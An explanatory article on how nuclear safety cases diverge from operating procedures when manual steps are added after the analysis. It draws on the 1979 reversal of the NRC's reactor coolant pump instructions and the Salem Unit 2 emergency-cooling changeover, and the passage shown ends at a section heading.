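# How safety cases diverge from operating procedures when manual steps are added after the analysis

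## Safety cases, worst-case analyses and operating procedures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, railways and offshore oil companies write safety cases, usually because a regulator will not let them operate without one. Much of the argument tends to rest on calculations about a severe accident, which assume the equipment is in the one fixed state that the analysts judged to be the worst. The people who run the plant follow written procedures and change them over the years. They add manual steps, such as shutting a valve or stopping a pump, often for a good reason, but the calculations stay the same. A divergence is a difference between the system as the safety case describes it and the system as the crew operates it under the procedures. It can arise after many such changes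 or after only one.

### The parts of a safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true, such as that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and anticipated faults. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence may be calculations, test results, operating records or data on human performance.

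A case also rests on assumptions, such as that a pump delivers a certain flow or that a technician reaches a certain valve within twenty minutes. When an assumption stops being true, even good evidence can fail to support the claim. This is why ONR expects operators to state the limits within which a case is valid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes the same restriction in its definition for advanced AI systems, which covers safety only in a given operational context.

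The safety case rests on a narrower safety analysis, which consists of the calculations and tests of how the system behaves in accidents. In ONR's scheme, the case includes fault analysis, a description of the plant and proof that its equipment works. Operating instructions are then derived from the case, along with operating limits, maintenance requirements and training. The analysis is therefore meant to come before the procedure, and someone who edits a procedure directly changes it without updating the reasoning behind it. ONR does expect the case to incorporate procedural changes, and it lists too little attention to the combined effect of many modifications among the symptoms of a poor safety case.

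Operating procedures can diverge widely from the safety case. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan with fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found that operators at the RAF's Kinloss base had not known that the original Nimrod safety case existed. According to ONR, people could access the full version from only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems. Haddon-Cave's criticisms went well beyond access to documents, but operators who do not know that a safety case exists can hardly check a new step against it.

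### The pressurised-water reactor and its emergency cooling

Most of the documented cases come from the pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Its uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water for the turbine. The reactor water is kept at around 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at about 300 °C. Large electric pumps, called reactor coolant pumps, circulate this water, and the crew can start and stop them from the control room.

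Radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops. This heat is around 6 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown and a little under 1 per cent a day later. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 per cent is 30 megawatts, so the core needs cooling water long after the crew has shut it down.

A loss-of-coolant accident is a break in the piping that lets water out faster than the normal supply can replace it. The US definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, includes breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. The pressure collapses within seconds after a large break, but after a small one the reactor can stay at high pressure for a long time while it slowly loses water.

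The emergency core cooling system responds in two phases. In the first, called injection, it pumps water from a large storage tank into the reactor. Water that escapes through the break collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Before the tank runs out, the pumps must switch to drawing from the sump, which begins the second phase, called recirculation.

The changeover can involve many manual steps, which are actions that a procedure requires a person to take. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reactor operators, describes the changeover at Salem Unit 2. Some valves there moved automatically, but the crew also had to carry out more than ten manual steps, starting when an alarm showed that the tank was low. The time budget for a manual step runs from the signal for it until the moment when it is too late. At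 Salem the alarm was the signal, so the tank level at which engineers set it determined how many minutes the crew had.

For the cooling to count as good enough under the Code of Federal Regulations, the highest calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, reacts with steam, which gives off hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. The same rule therefore caps oxidation at 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen at 1 per cent of what the cladding around the fuel could produce if all of it reacted. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) reports that regulators used the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for a simpler aim, keeping the core in a shape that water can still cool.

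### Worst cases and credited actions

Nobody can calculate every possible accident, because a pipe may break at any point and to any width, with the reactor at any power and any of its pumps out for repair. US operators must calculate enough breaks of different sizes, locations and other properties to give assurance that they have included the most severe. This usually produces a worst-case configuration, the fixed set of equipment states and failures assumed to give the most severe result.

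In a bounding analysis, analysts calculate the result for one such severe case and take it to cover all the milder ones. Let R(c) be the result in configuration c, such as the peak cladding temperature. The analysts calculate R(w) for the worst-case configuration w and check that it is below the limit. They then rely on R(c) ≤ R(w) for every other configuration c they considered. The inequality gives no assurance about configurations they did not consider, even if R(w) is far below the limit.

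In *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the Safety Case Forum, a group of UK nuclear operators, gives two reasons for assuming the worst case: uncertainty and convenience. If analysts do not know exactly how radioactive a liquid is, they can use the top of the range. If a site holds many sealed radioactive sources, they can treat every one as though it were the strongest and do the calculation once.

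The guide also describes the drawbacks. Pessimistic inputs multiply, so three of them, each ten times worse than the best estimate, can inflate a calculated dose a thousandfold. That margin covers only those three inputs and does not help with an event that the calculation leaves out. The guide gives the example of a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself, where an analyst who used the average activity would miss whole sequences of faults. The industry calls this a cliff-edge effect, where a small change in a condition makes the outcome disproportionately worse.

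Regulators partly define the worst case through the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, applies the criterion by having analysts assume the worst single failure anywhere in the safety equipment they rely on. The US general design criteria, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*, require a plant's own emergency power supplies to meet the same criterion. For a plant with two emergency diesel generators, analysts assume that one fails to start and work out whether the pumps powered by the other can cool the core.

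ONR adds further assumptions to the single failure. The analysis should start from the most onerous state that the operating rules permit, with the worst permitted combination of equipment out for maintenance. It should not count on ordinary equipment that might happen to help, and it should assume that unqualified equipment misbehaves if that would make things worse. The worst case therefore depends partly on the rules in force when someone calculated it, and a later instruction that permits a new state can create a new worst case.

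A credited action is an action, human or automatic, that the safety analysis relies on. If the calculation assumes that a pump starts thirty seconds into the accident, the analysts have credited that start. According to the NRC, the original designers of nuclear plants relied on automatic starts for most safety systems, and the regulator approved a limited number of operator actions where the plant had justified them. ONR accepts a human action only if the crew has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault, suitable procedures and training. A US industry standard that the NRC uses in its reviews applies the single-failure idea to people by accepting a safety-related manual action only if one mistaken manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

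Analysts give no benefit to an uncredited action. This is cautious if the action can only help, but a calculation that omits the action also omits any harm it might do.

Some US rules may soon loosen. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let plants offer alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria and depart from the general design criteria without a formal exemption. Conservative analysis would remain the method for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, as the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards notes in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

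### Why procedures change faster than the analysis

An operating procedure is the written steps that operators follow in normal work or in an emergency. In the United States, each plant's owner writes its emergency procedures, generally from guidelines that groups of reactor owners drew up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. These procedures are mostly organized by symptom, such as falling pressure or rising temperature, so that the crew can act before it knows what has broken. The safety analysis covers each accident separately. A step written for one accident will therefore come up in any other accident with the same symptom, possibly including the bounding one.

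A runbook is the operating procedure of a software or AI operations team. The engineers who respond to outages usually write it, often just after they discover something missing during an outage, and in many teams they can edit it within minutes.

Even at a nuclear plant, adding a line to a procedure takes much less work than redoing the safety analysis. Operators may add one because a training exercise showed that an instruction confuses people, or because the crew needs a way to work around a component that is out for repair. Redoing the analysis takes specialists and validated computer models, and sometimes the regulator's approval. ONR expects operators to handle day-to-day changes through change control, and to reassess the whole safety case at least every ten years unless they can justify a longer gap. US operators must report changes and errors in their cooling calculations at least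 once a year, or within 30 days if these shift the calculated cladding temperature by more than 50 °F. That reporting duty does not require them to recalculate each time they add a line to a procedure.

A procedure can be edited faster than its safety analysis can be revised. Before a proposed change is made, change screening checks whether it affects the safety analysis and needs review or approval. If the screener wrongly decides that it does not, the new manual step goes into use while the safety case still relies on the old calculation.

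### Three kinds of divergence

An unmodelled step is an action in the procedure that the analysis never included. One arose in 1995 at Prairie Island, another US nuclear plant, when staff found that an emergency water intake could not deliver the flow that the plant's safety analysis report required after an earthquake. According to the NRC, the company decided to have operators shut off nonessential users of cooling water by hand. It assumed they would have time because a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would survive for at least an hour. The company wrote a safety analysis for the new arrangement, but the analysis that the NRC had approved included neither the manual step nor the assumption about the canal. The NRC concluded that operators could now cause failures that nobody had evaluated by omitting the step or doing it incorrectly, and it took enforcement action.

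A credited step is altered when the analysis includes the action but the procedure now requires people to perform it differently, later or in less time. At Salem, for example, the owner rewrote the emergency procedures for the switch from the tank to the sump in March 1996. The new version gave the crew less time and in some cases interrupted the flow of water to the core. This changed the basis on which the NRC had approved the switchover.

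People also skip written steps or improvise unwritten ones. This can be just as dangerous, but finding it requires observing the work, because comparing documents won't reveal it. The subject here is unmodelled steps and altered credited steps, which are on paper before any accident happens, so a reviewer could in principle catch them. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an improvisation that works well tends to be added to the next edition of the procedure, where it becomes an unmodelled step.

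## Why a later operator action can be worse than the analysed worst case

A bounding analysis relies on the premise that no fixed configuration of pumps running or stopped and valves open or shut gives a worse result than the analysed worst case. A manual step changes the configuration partway through the accident, so the result also depends on when the crew acts. The old analysis covers the new procedure only if the result is no worse than the analysed worst case whenever someone might carry out the step.

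Analysts who have calculated an accident with a pump stopped from the start, and again with the pump running throughout, already have two of those values, for t = 0 and for a step that never happens. If R only rises or only falls as t grows, any time in between gives a result between these two. But if R peaks in the middle, both calculated values can be well below the limit while the peak is above it.

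Even a simple system can produce such a peak. Suppose a system can stay safe in either of two states, A and B, and uses up some reserve while it is in A. Let m(t) be the reserve left after time t in A. State A needs very little reserve, but B works only if the system enters it with at least some larger amount, M. Switching early is safe because m(t) is still above M, and never switching is safe because the remaining reserve is enough for A. Switching after m(t) has dropped below M puts the system into a state it cannot sustain. If something later refills the reserve to at least M, switching becomes safe again, so it is dangerous only between those two times.

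In the summer of 1979, reactor manufacturers found that stopping the reactor coolant pumps partway through a loss-of-coolant accident in a pressurised-water reactor could be worse than either stopping them at the start or leaving them running. By then, the reactor system could have lost too much water to keep the core covered once the pumps stopped. About three months before this finding, the NRC had told operators to keep the pumps running.

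### The instruction to keep the pumps running

Analysts at the time usually assumed that, in a loss-of-coolant accident, the plant lost its outside electricity supply when the reactor shut down. The reactor coolant pumps run on that supply, so in the calculation they coasted to a stop. This was usually the more severe assumption for large breaks, and analysts applied it to small breaks without calculations showing that it was more severe there too. *Analysis Summary in Support of an Early RC Pump Trip*, produced by the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox in August 1979, confirms that the company's earlier small-break analyses had used the same assumption.

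NRC's *Issue 9*, a summary in the agency's catalogue of safety issues, notes that the safety evaluations used in licensing did not count on running pumps. Assuming that the pumps would stop looked cautious because running pumps help to cool the core, but nothing in the plant ensured that they would stop. If the outside power supply stayed on, which was the likelier case, the pumps would keep running until somebody switched them off or they failed.

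On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and the reactor slowly lost water through it. The core stayed cool as long as the reactor coolant pumps ran, and severe damage followed after the crew stopped them. The NRC based its next instruction on these two facts, according to a draft staff paper that Stello (1982), in *CRGR Meeting Number 20*, sent to the committee that reviews new NRC requirements. The NRC issued a bulletin to owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants on 5 April and two more, for Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants, on 14 April. The bulletins required crews to keep some of the reactor coolant pumps running if emergency injection started while the pumps were on. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants had to keep at least one pump running in each loop, the circuit that joins the reactor to a steam generator. Westinghouse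 plants had to keep at least one running if they had two loops, and at least two if they had three or four.

Westinghouse objected that nobody had analysed a small break with the pumps left on, and about half the owners of its plants also objected to the instruction.

Three Mile Island provided weaker evidence for keeping the pumps running than it seemed to. The pumps there ran for a long time while water escaped, and then they stopped. That sequence is equally consistent with the idea that running pumps protect the core and the idea that stopping them late is dangerous. It did not show what would happen if a crew stopped them in the first few minutes. An instruction to keep the pumps running also could not guarantee that they would keep working. Combustion Engineering later told the NRC that a prolonged accident would probably damage them because of trouble with bearings, seals, vibration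 and cooling water.

### Early stop, no stop and late stop

On 5 June the NRC asked plant owners to study small breaks further, including the effect of the pumps. Babcock & Wilcox briefed the agency on its results in early July.

If a break a few inches wide opens in the pipe between a pump and the reactor and the pumps stop early, steam and water separate. The liquid settles in the reactor vessel and the low parts of the piping, and a larger share of what leaves through the break is steam, which carries away much less mass than water. Injection keeps enough water around the fuel to cool it by boiling.

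If the pumps keep running, they mix the steam and water and circulate the mixture through the system. More liquid reaches the break, so the reactor loses water faster. Babcock & Wilcox calculated that in the larger of the small breaks, steam would fill more than 90 per cent of the system's volume within about 300 seconds. The calculations showed that the mixture cools the fuel adequately at any proportion of steam, as long as it keeps moving. Eventually the pressure falls far enough for the low-pressure injection pumps, which deliver much more water, to refill the system.

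A late stop combines the water loss of the second case with the still water of the first. The mixture collapses, and the remaining liquid falls to the bottom of the vessel and into the low piping. Nearly still steam then surrounds the fuel, which heats up until injection restores the water level.

A short delay in stopping the pumps does no harm and may help slightly. The signal for emergency injection comes when the reactor pressure falls to a set value. For a break of 0.1 square feet, steam took up about 2 per cent of the system at that signal if the pumps were still running, compared with 8 per cent if they had stopped when the reactor shut down. Flow from the running pumps keeps the hottest water cooler, so less of it flashes to steam. As the delay increases, the outcome improves a little, becomes much worse and then recovers.

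### The size of the window

Babcock & Wilcox modelled breaks with areas from 0.025 to 0.2 square feet, equivalent to round holes about 2 to 6 inches across. For three of them, it simulated the pumps stopping when steam filled 90 per cent of the system, because it expected this to produce close to the highest fuel temperatures. In these runs, the core then went without adequate water for 550 to 625 seconds.

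The engineers estimated that the cladding would heat up by 6.5 °F (3.6 °C) per second if no heat escaped from it. Starting at about 550 °F, it would pass the regulatory limit of 2,200 °F after about 250 seconds, less than half the time it spent uncovered. The company called the estimate extremely conservative, since passing steam would carry off some heat. It still expected the temperature to exceed the limit under more realistic heat transfer assumptions, if the fuel's power was distributed as licensing calculations assumed. These calculations assumed that both high-pressure injection pumps were working. The company saw little point in repeating them for one pump, because the temperature already exceeded the limit with two.

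Babcock & Wilcox's follow-up, *Supplemental Small Break Analysis*, described when a stop would be dangerous if only one high-pressure injection pump worked. The hole sizes in the table are calculated from the areas.

| Break area (square feet) | Equivalent round hole (inches) | Stop times that could exceed the limit (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4 | none |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 180 to 400 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 250 to 2,350 |
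| 0.075 | 3.7 | 300 to 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 450 to 4,350 |
| 0.025 | 2.1 | 2,500 to 8,000, by extrapolation |

These ranges are deliberately wide. Babcock & Wilcox thought the 0.2 and 0.025 square foot breaks might have no dangerous times. For the sizes in between, the dangerous period begins within several minutes and can last more than an hour. It ends when the low-pressure pumps start, which happens sooner in a larger break because the pressure falls faster.

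For the 0.3 square foot break, the worst of the three results came from stopping the pumps at the intermediate steam fraction. When they stopped with the system 63 per cent full of steam, the core never uncovered. At 83 per cent it was uncovered for 350 seconds, and at 95 per cent for 170, because by then the other injection systems were about to start. All three results were acceptable, but an analyst who had tried only the 95 per cent case would have missed the worst one.

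No one break size is the worst for every stop time, so the analysts have to search over size and time together. A stop at 350 seconds is dangerous for a break of 0.1 square feet and harmless for one of 0.05, while at 3,500 seconds the reverse is true. Other variables also matter, such as the break's location. A break in the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor gave an uncovered period 175 seconds shorter than one of equal size on the cold side. The NRC staff estimated that a complete map for each reactor design would take tens of computer runs, at thousands of dollars each, and hundreds of hours of an analyst's time. They called this prohibitively expensive, and admitted that without the map they could not say exactly where the dangerous region began and ended.

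Unlike the analysts, the control room crew does not know the size of the break. Stopping the pumps is safe for every break size only if the crew does it before the earliest window opens, which Babcock & Wilcox put at two to three minutes after the low-pressure signal. A crew that misses this deadline should probably leave the pumps on, but a power failure or a broken seal could still stop them during a window.

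### The reversal

On 20 July 1979, Babcock & Wilcox sent its customers new guidelines for crews to stop all the reactor coolant pumps if the reactor shut down and low pressure started high-pressure injection. Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering also found that stopping the pumps late could overheat the fuel in their designs. On 26 July, less than four months after its first bulletin, the NRC reversed the April instructions and ordered crews at all three manufacturers' plants to stop every pump under the same two conditions.

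Stopping the pumps by hand brought the plant back into line with the old calculation, in which analysts had assumed that a power failure stopped them early. Babcock & Wilcox checked that a prompt stop at the low-pressure signal gave no worse result than its earlier small-break analyses. The stop, which had been an assumption that nobody was responsible for meeting, became a credited action that the crew had to complete within a few minutes.

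In November 1979 an NRC task force published NUREG-0623, a report on delayed pump stops in small-break accidents. It recommended equipment to stop the pumps automatically if stopping them proved necessary. The industry replied that operators had enough time to stop them by hand. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also questioned the need for automatic equipment and asked for more study, which took several years.

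### Whether the danger was real

The calculations that exceeded the limit followed Appendix K, the US rules for conservative accident analysis. Babcock & Wilcox identified three required assumptions that raised the calculated temperature: 20 per cent more decay heat than the standard estimate, only one high-pressure and one low-pressure injection pump available, and power concentrated near the top of the core, where the fuel is hardest to cool. If these assumptions alone pushed the temperature over the limit, the April instruction had been safe in practice, and reversing it only kept the calculated temperature within the limit.

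To test this, the company recalculated one of the worst cases, a 0.05 square foot break with the pumps stopping at 90 per cent steam. It used the standard decay heat, a power distribution typical of normal operation, and both sets of injection pumps. In this calculation, the core was uncovered for about 375 seconds and the peak temperature stayed below 1,900 °F. In 1979 the company concluded that, under realistic assumptions, a stop at any time would meet the limit.

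By 1982 it was less confident. Its representatives said at a meeting, recorded in the draft paper from Stello, that a realistic calculation gave 1,900 to 2,000 °F. They could not rule out a break that would push the temperature above 2,200 °F if the pumps stopped at the worst moment. They considered the need to stop the pumps real, not a product of Appendix K. Combustion Engineering had done only limited realistic work, which found acceptable results for any delay if everything else went as expected. But with one high-pressure injection pump out of action, the fuel overheated for a range of breaks, including some 2 to 4 inches wide on the hot side.

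The NRC staff doubted that more realistic calculations would settle the matter in the industry's favour. Very few existed, and the staff expected that even if all of them met the limit, they would meet it only narrowly. Appendix K adds less margin for small breaks than for large ones, so relaxing it would gain less.

Experiments at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small research reactor in Idaho, supported the basic physics. Test L3-6 simulated a small break with the pumps running, and part of the core uncovered when the pumps stopped late in the sequence. Pelayo (1990) analysed a July 1983 LOFT test of a delayed pump stop, with a break equivalent to 3 inches in a full-size plant. The NRC required the companies whose computer models it had approved to reproduce L3-6 with them, and all except Exxon Nuclear did so acceptably.

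Agreement on a small test reactor did not carry over to large plants. NRC's *Resolution of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* (1983), a letter to plant owners, reported that the models differed on whether the pumps needed to stop, and attributed this to subtle differences between the computer programs. The NRC therefore gave substantial weight to the judgement of the designers and plant owners, almost all of whom held that stopping the pumps late could damage the core in some small breaks with reduced injection. A few owners wanted to keep the pumps running in every event, but the NRC thought they had not considered what would happen if the pumps stopped later.

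The owners of Westinghouse plants reported the most reassuring results. NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* (1985) says that their best-estimate calculations gave a peak temperature of 1,255 °F for stopping the pumps at any time, at least 600 °F cooler than Babcock & Wilcox's realistic result. Differences in plant design may explain much of the gap, but the models had already given different results for full-size plants. In the same review, the staff warned against taking the owners' calculated values for other accidents as absolute.

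This evidence suggests that the danger was more than an artefact of the rules. Realistic assumptions brought the temperature below the limit in the cases the companies calculated, but the Babcock & Wilcox result depended on both sets of injection pumps working, and Combustion Engineering found overheating when one high-pressure pump failed. A pump failing to start is an ordinary fault. The calculations do not settle whether the danger exists when all of a plant's equipment is working, at least in the Babcock & Wilcox design.

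### Manual stopping under conditions

Even if an early stop was safe in every small break, stopping the pumps whenever the pressure fell would have caused problems in other accidents that also lower the pressure. In a steam generator tube rupture, for example, reactor water leaks through a broken tube into the turbine's water supply. Such accidents were much more likely than a small break in the main piping, and the pumps are useful in them because they drive a spray that lets the crew reduce pressure gently. Without the spray, some plants have to open a relief valve, and the NRC staff noted in 1982 that these valves still often failed to close. A valve stuck open is a small loss-of-coolant accident, which is how the Three Mile Island accident began. Stopping the pumps also leaves hot, still water at the top of the reactor vessel, where it can flash to steam and confuse the crew.

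The safety analysis at least covered a needless stop, because the analysts had assumed that the pumps were unavailable. The NRC still wanted a signal that crews could use to decide whether to stop the pumps, as a small break required, or leave them on, as a tube rupture required. Combustion Engineering proposed stopping two of the four pumps at once and the other two only after the crew confirmed a loss of coolant. LOFT researchers suggested monitoring the electrical power drawn by the pump motors, which falls roughly in proportion to the coolant's density as steam mixes into it. In the L3-6 test, this relationship held for about five minutes, until the bubbles merged and the pumps lost much of their effect.

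The staff also considered whether operators or automatic equipment should stop the pumps. They estimated that an operator was about six times as likely as an automatic system to fail to do so within five minutes of the signal. Westinghouse, however, cited simulator exercises in which operators stopped the pumps within one minute. The staff favoured manual action wherever an owner could justify it, which they expected might not be possible at a few plants.

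The justification required owners to show by conservative calculation that the plant met the cooling limits if the crew acted no earlier than two minutes after the signal. Owners also had to estimate how long the crew really had under the most probable conditions, and describe what it should do if it missed that time. The NRC's 1983 letter replaced the July 1979 bulletins and let each owner decide how to treat the pumps. Owners could still leave them running, but had to supply the technical basis for doing so.

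In June 1985 the NRC accepted manual stopping of the reactor coolant pumps at Westinghouse plants. The owners had shown that every plant met the limits if the crew acted within two minutes. They offered three possible signals for stopping the pumps: reactor pressure, the difference between reactor pressure and steam pressure, and the margin by which the coolant was below its boiling point. The staff thought reactor pressure alone would prevent the fewest needless stops. The owners also decided the procedures needed no extra steps for a crew that missed the signal, because their best-estimate results were acceptable whenever the pumps were stopped.

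In May 1986, NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* extended the acceptance to Babcock & Wilcox plants, where crews would stop the pumps when the coolant lost its margin below boiling. The NRC still asked each owner about instrument errors, possible pump problems, operator training and procedures, because the calculations the owners had submitted jointly did not cover individual plants.

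## When the written steps take longer than the time available

A two-minute limit for stopping the reactor coolant pumps protects the fuel only if crews can meet it. This gets harder as a procedure gets longer. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, an evaluation in November 1995 found that crews might not finish the changeover from tank to sump in time. The plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, based its March 1996 procedure on the assumption that the cooling water could stop for up to five minutes.

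### How long the tank lasts

The crew has V/Q minutes to complete the changeover, where V is the usable volume of water in the tank in gallons and Q is the outflow in gallons per minute. The usable volume is the water between the low-level alarm and the level at which the pumps have to stop.

At Salem, V was 129,300 gallons, according to NRC's *Supplement to Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1998). For a pipe break with the reactor at or near its operating temperature, the owner assumed an outflow of 15,000 gallons per minute, which gives about 8.5 minutes. For a break after a shutdown, once the reactor has cooled below 350 °F, the crew starts fewer pumps, so the owner assumed 7,000 gallons per minute, which gives about 18.5 minutes.

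If the steps follow one another and take t₁, t₂, …, tₙ minutes, the margin is V/Q − (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ). A new step adds a term to the sum, and a confirmation lengthens existing terms. Ten extra seconds on each of ten steps uses 100 seconds, about a fifth of the time available if that is 8.5 minutes. Faster pumps shorten the time available. If the outflow at Salem rose by 10 per cent, to 16,500 gallons per minute, the crew would lose about 47 seconds.

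Therefore, no single assumption about the pumps is cautious for every purpose. To be cautious about cooling, an analyst assumes that the pumps deliver little water, but to be cautious about time, the analyst has to assume that they deliver a lot, because strong pumps empty the tank sooner.

Setting the alarm higher gives the crew more time, but a crew that switches too early may connect the pumps to a sump that does not yet hold enough water, as NRC's *Issue 24* explains. The alarm level is also inexact. Stone's *Semiautomatic Switchover of ECCS from Injection to Recirculation* (1989), the letter that enclosed Salem's licence amendment, set it at 15.25 feet above the instrument connections and allowed an error of a foot either way.

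### The changeover approved in 1989

In April 1980 the NRC accepted a fully manual changeover at Unit 2 but required the owner to design an automatic one. The NRC and the owner took nine years to settle the design. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989) approved a semi-automatic system meant to keep water flowing to the core without interruption.

When the level in the tank fell to the low-level alarm, the system opened the valves between the sump and the low-pressure pumps. Once these were fully open, it closed the valves between the tank and the same pumps, which kept running throughout. It also started the cooling water for the heat exchangers and connected the suction lines of the two sets of higher-pressure pumps.

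The operators had to do the remaining steps. The higher-pressure pumps could not draw from the sump directly, so the operators had to feed them from the outlet of the low-pressure pumps and then shut their lines to the tank. They also had to stop the containment spray pumps, which draw from the same tank and spray water into the building to lower its pressure.

The new 1989 design removed a manual step that had largely defeated the purpose of automation. An NRC regional office had required the plant to cut power to the sump valves during normal operation so that a stray signal could not open them. This was a reasonable precaution for keeping the containment sealed, but after an accident someone had to restore power at an electrical panel outside the control room before the valves could move. Under the new design, the valves kept their power and operators armed them from the control room.

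The amount of manual work depends on the break. After a large break, the low-pressure pumps can cool the core alone, and the changeover is essentially complete once they draw from the sump. In some small breaks, the reactor pressure stays too high for these pumps, so the core depends on the higher-pressure pumps and the crew has to make the extra connections. A small break can therefore leave a smaller margin than a large one, even when the tank lasts longer. In that case, an analyst who looked only for the shortest time budget would pick the wrong worst case.

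The NRC put the time available for the manual steps at about 18 minutes. The staff reasoned that the outflow from the tank would fall by about half once the low-pressure pumps had switched to the sump. The time gained depends on when the tank valves close. If the outflow is Q until s minutes after the alarm and Q/2 from then on, a volume V of water lasts 2V/Q − s minutes. With V at 129,300 gallons and Q at 15,000 gallons per minute, that is about 17 minutes if the valves close at once. If they never close, the water lasts V/Q, or 8.6 minutes, so one stuck valve can halve the time available.

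Each minute of delay in closing the valves leaves the crew two minutes less for the remaining steps, because a minute has passed and the tank will also empty a minute sooner. At Salem, some of the delay came from manual steps, since the valves moved only after an operator had checked the water level in the sump and armed the system. The NRC's 1989 evaluation described the crew as arming the system before the alarm. Under the plant's procedure, however, the crew turned to those instructions only when the alarm sounded, so the check and the arming both used up some of the available time.

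### The shortfall

NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-60* (1997) lists four things the owner took into account in its 1995 and 1996 evaluations, two of which affected how long the steps took. The owner allowed for uncertainty in the time operators needed for particular actions. It had also introduced three-point communication, in which one person gives an instruction, a second repeats it and the first confirms that the repetition is right. This catches misheard orders but adds a few seconds to each one.

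The other two mainly affected how long the tank lasted. The containment spray pumps delivered more water than earlier calculations had assumed, and the owner found single equipment failures that were more limiting than those it had considered before. In the worst of these, according to the NRC, the valve between the tank and the low-pressure pumps would not close automatically. The crew would then have to carry out extra contingency steps.

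For each of two accidents, the owner compared the time it allotted the crew for the whole changeover, counted from the low-level alarm, with the time until the tank reached a lower alarm, called low-low. At the low-low alarm, the procedure required operators to stop every emergency cooling pump drawing from the tank. The accumulator in the table is a pressurised tank that empties into the reactor when reactor pressure falls, and a break in its connecting pipe is a kind of small loss-of-coolant accident.

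| Accident | Time allotted (minutes) | Time until the low-low alarm (minutes) | Time without injection (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small break | 11.8 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| Accumulator line break | 12.9 | 7.9 | 5.0 |

A later NRC notice gives the small-break total as 11.3 minutes. Notice 97-60 is more complete and includes the tank times for both accidents, so its figures are a better basis for the subtraction.

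The owner calculated the allotted times rather than measuring how fast crews worked. To give the operators as much time as possible, it worked out how long injection could stop with the fuel still under water and added that to the tank time. The interruptions were harmless by this calculation, but it assumed that injection resumed on schedule. It did not cover a crew that needed another minute or a pump that failed to restart.

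### Stopping and restarting the pumps

The instruction to stop the pumps at the low-low level was meant to protect them. When a tank is nearly empty, the water can form a vortex that draws air into the suction pipe, which can wreck a pump. A plant that loses its emergency pumps this way loses recirculation as well as injection. Deleting the instruction would therefore not have solved the problem.

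However, the instruction created a cliff-edge effect when the changeover ran late. A crew that needed just ten more seconds when the low-low alarm sounded had to stop the pumps in the middle of the accident, complete the valve changes and restart the pumps. This left the core without injection in the meantime, whereas finishing ten seconds before the alarm would have avoided any interruption.

The owner's analysis now depended on these stops and restarts, which the 1989 design was meant to make unnecessary. The NRC staff objected that the stops and restarts gave operators more chances to make a mistake, under bad conditions and with little time. Pumps may also fail to restart soon after stopping, and the pump vendors advised against trying. If the interruption uncovered the fuel, the fuel would heat up again, as it had at the start of the accident, and the cladding would be more likely to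 fail. The staff thought this could breach the federal requirement for long-term cooling.

The owner's risk study and a 1995 NRC review both ranked the changeover among the most risk-significant operator actions at Salem. *Estimated Net Value and Uncertainty for Automating ECCS Switchover at PWRs* (Brideau, Comes and colleagues, 1996) studied the changeover instruction by instruction, with a semi-automatic system based on the one at Unit 2. It estimated that converting a manual plant to such a system would prevent about 1.7 core-damage accidents per 100,000 years of reactor operation. Important contributors to the risk included human errors that disabled both sets of equipment at once and failure to open the right procedure.

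That estimate is uncertain. An earlier NRC estimate put the benefit at about 1.5 accidents per million reactor-years, less than a tenth as much. Brideau and colleagues concluded that even the larger benefit did not justify the cost of converting existing plants, and the NRC closed the issue without new requirements. But Salem had already installed the system, and a month after the study came out, its owner adopted a procedure that gave up part of the benefit.

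### The evidence for the crew's times

The owner tested crews on its simulator, a working copy of the control room, to support the new times. But the simulator could not model the tank valve failing to close, the case that left the least time, so the crews did not have to carry out the procedure's contingency steps for that failure. The NRC concluded that the owner lacked adequate evidence for the reduced time in that case.

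The owner's analysis also left out credible mistakes, such as skipping a step or operating the wrong valve. An operator who makes one needs time to notice and correct it.

### Two documents that agreed

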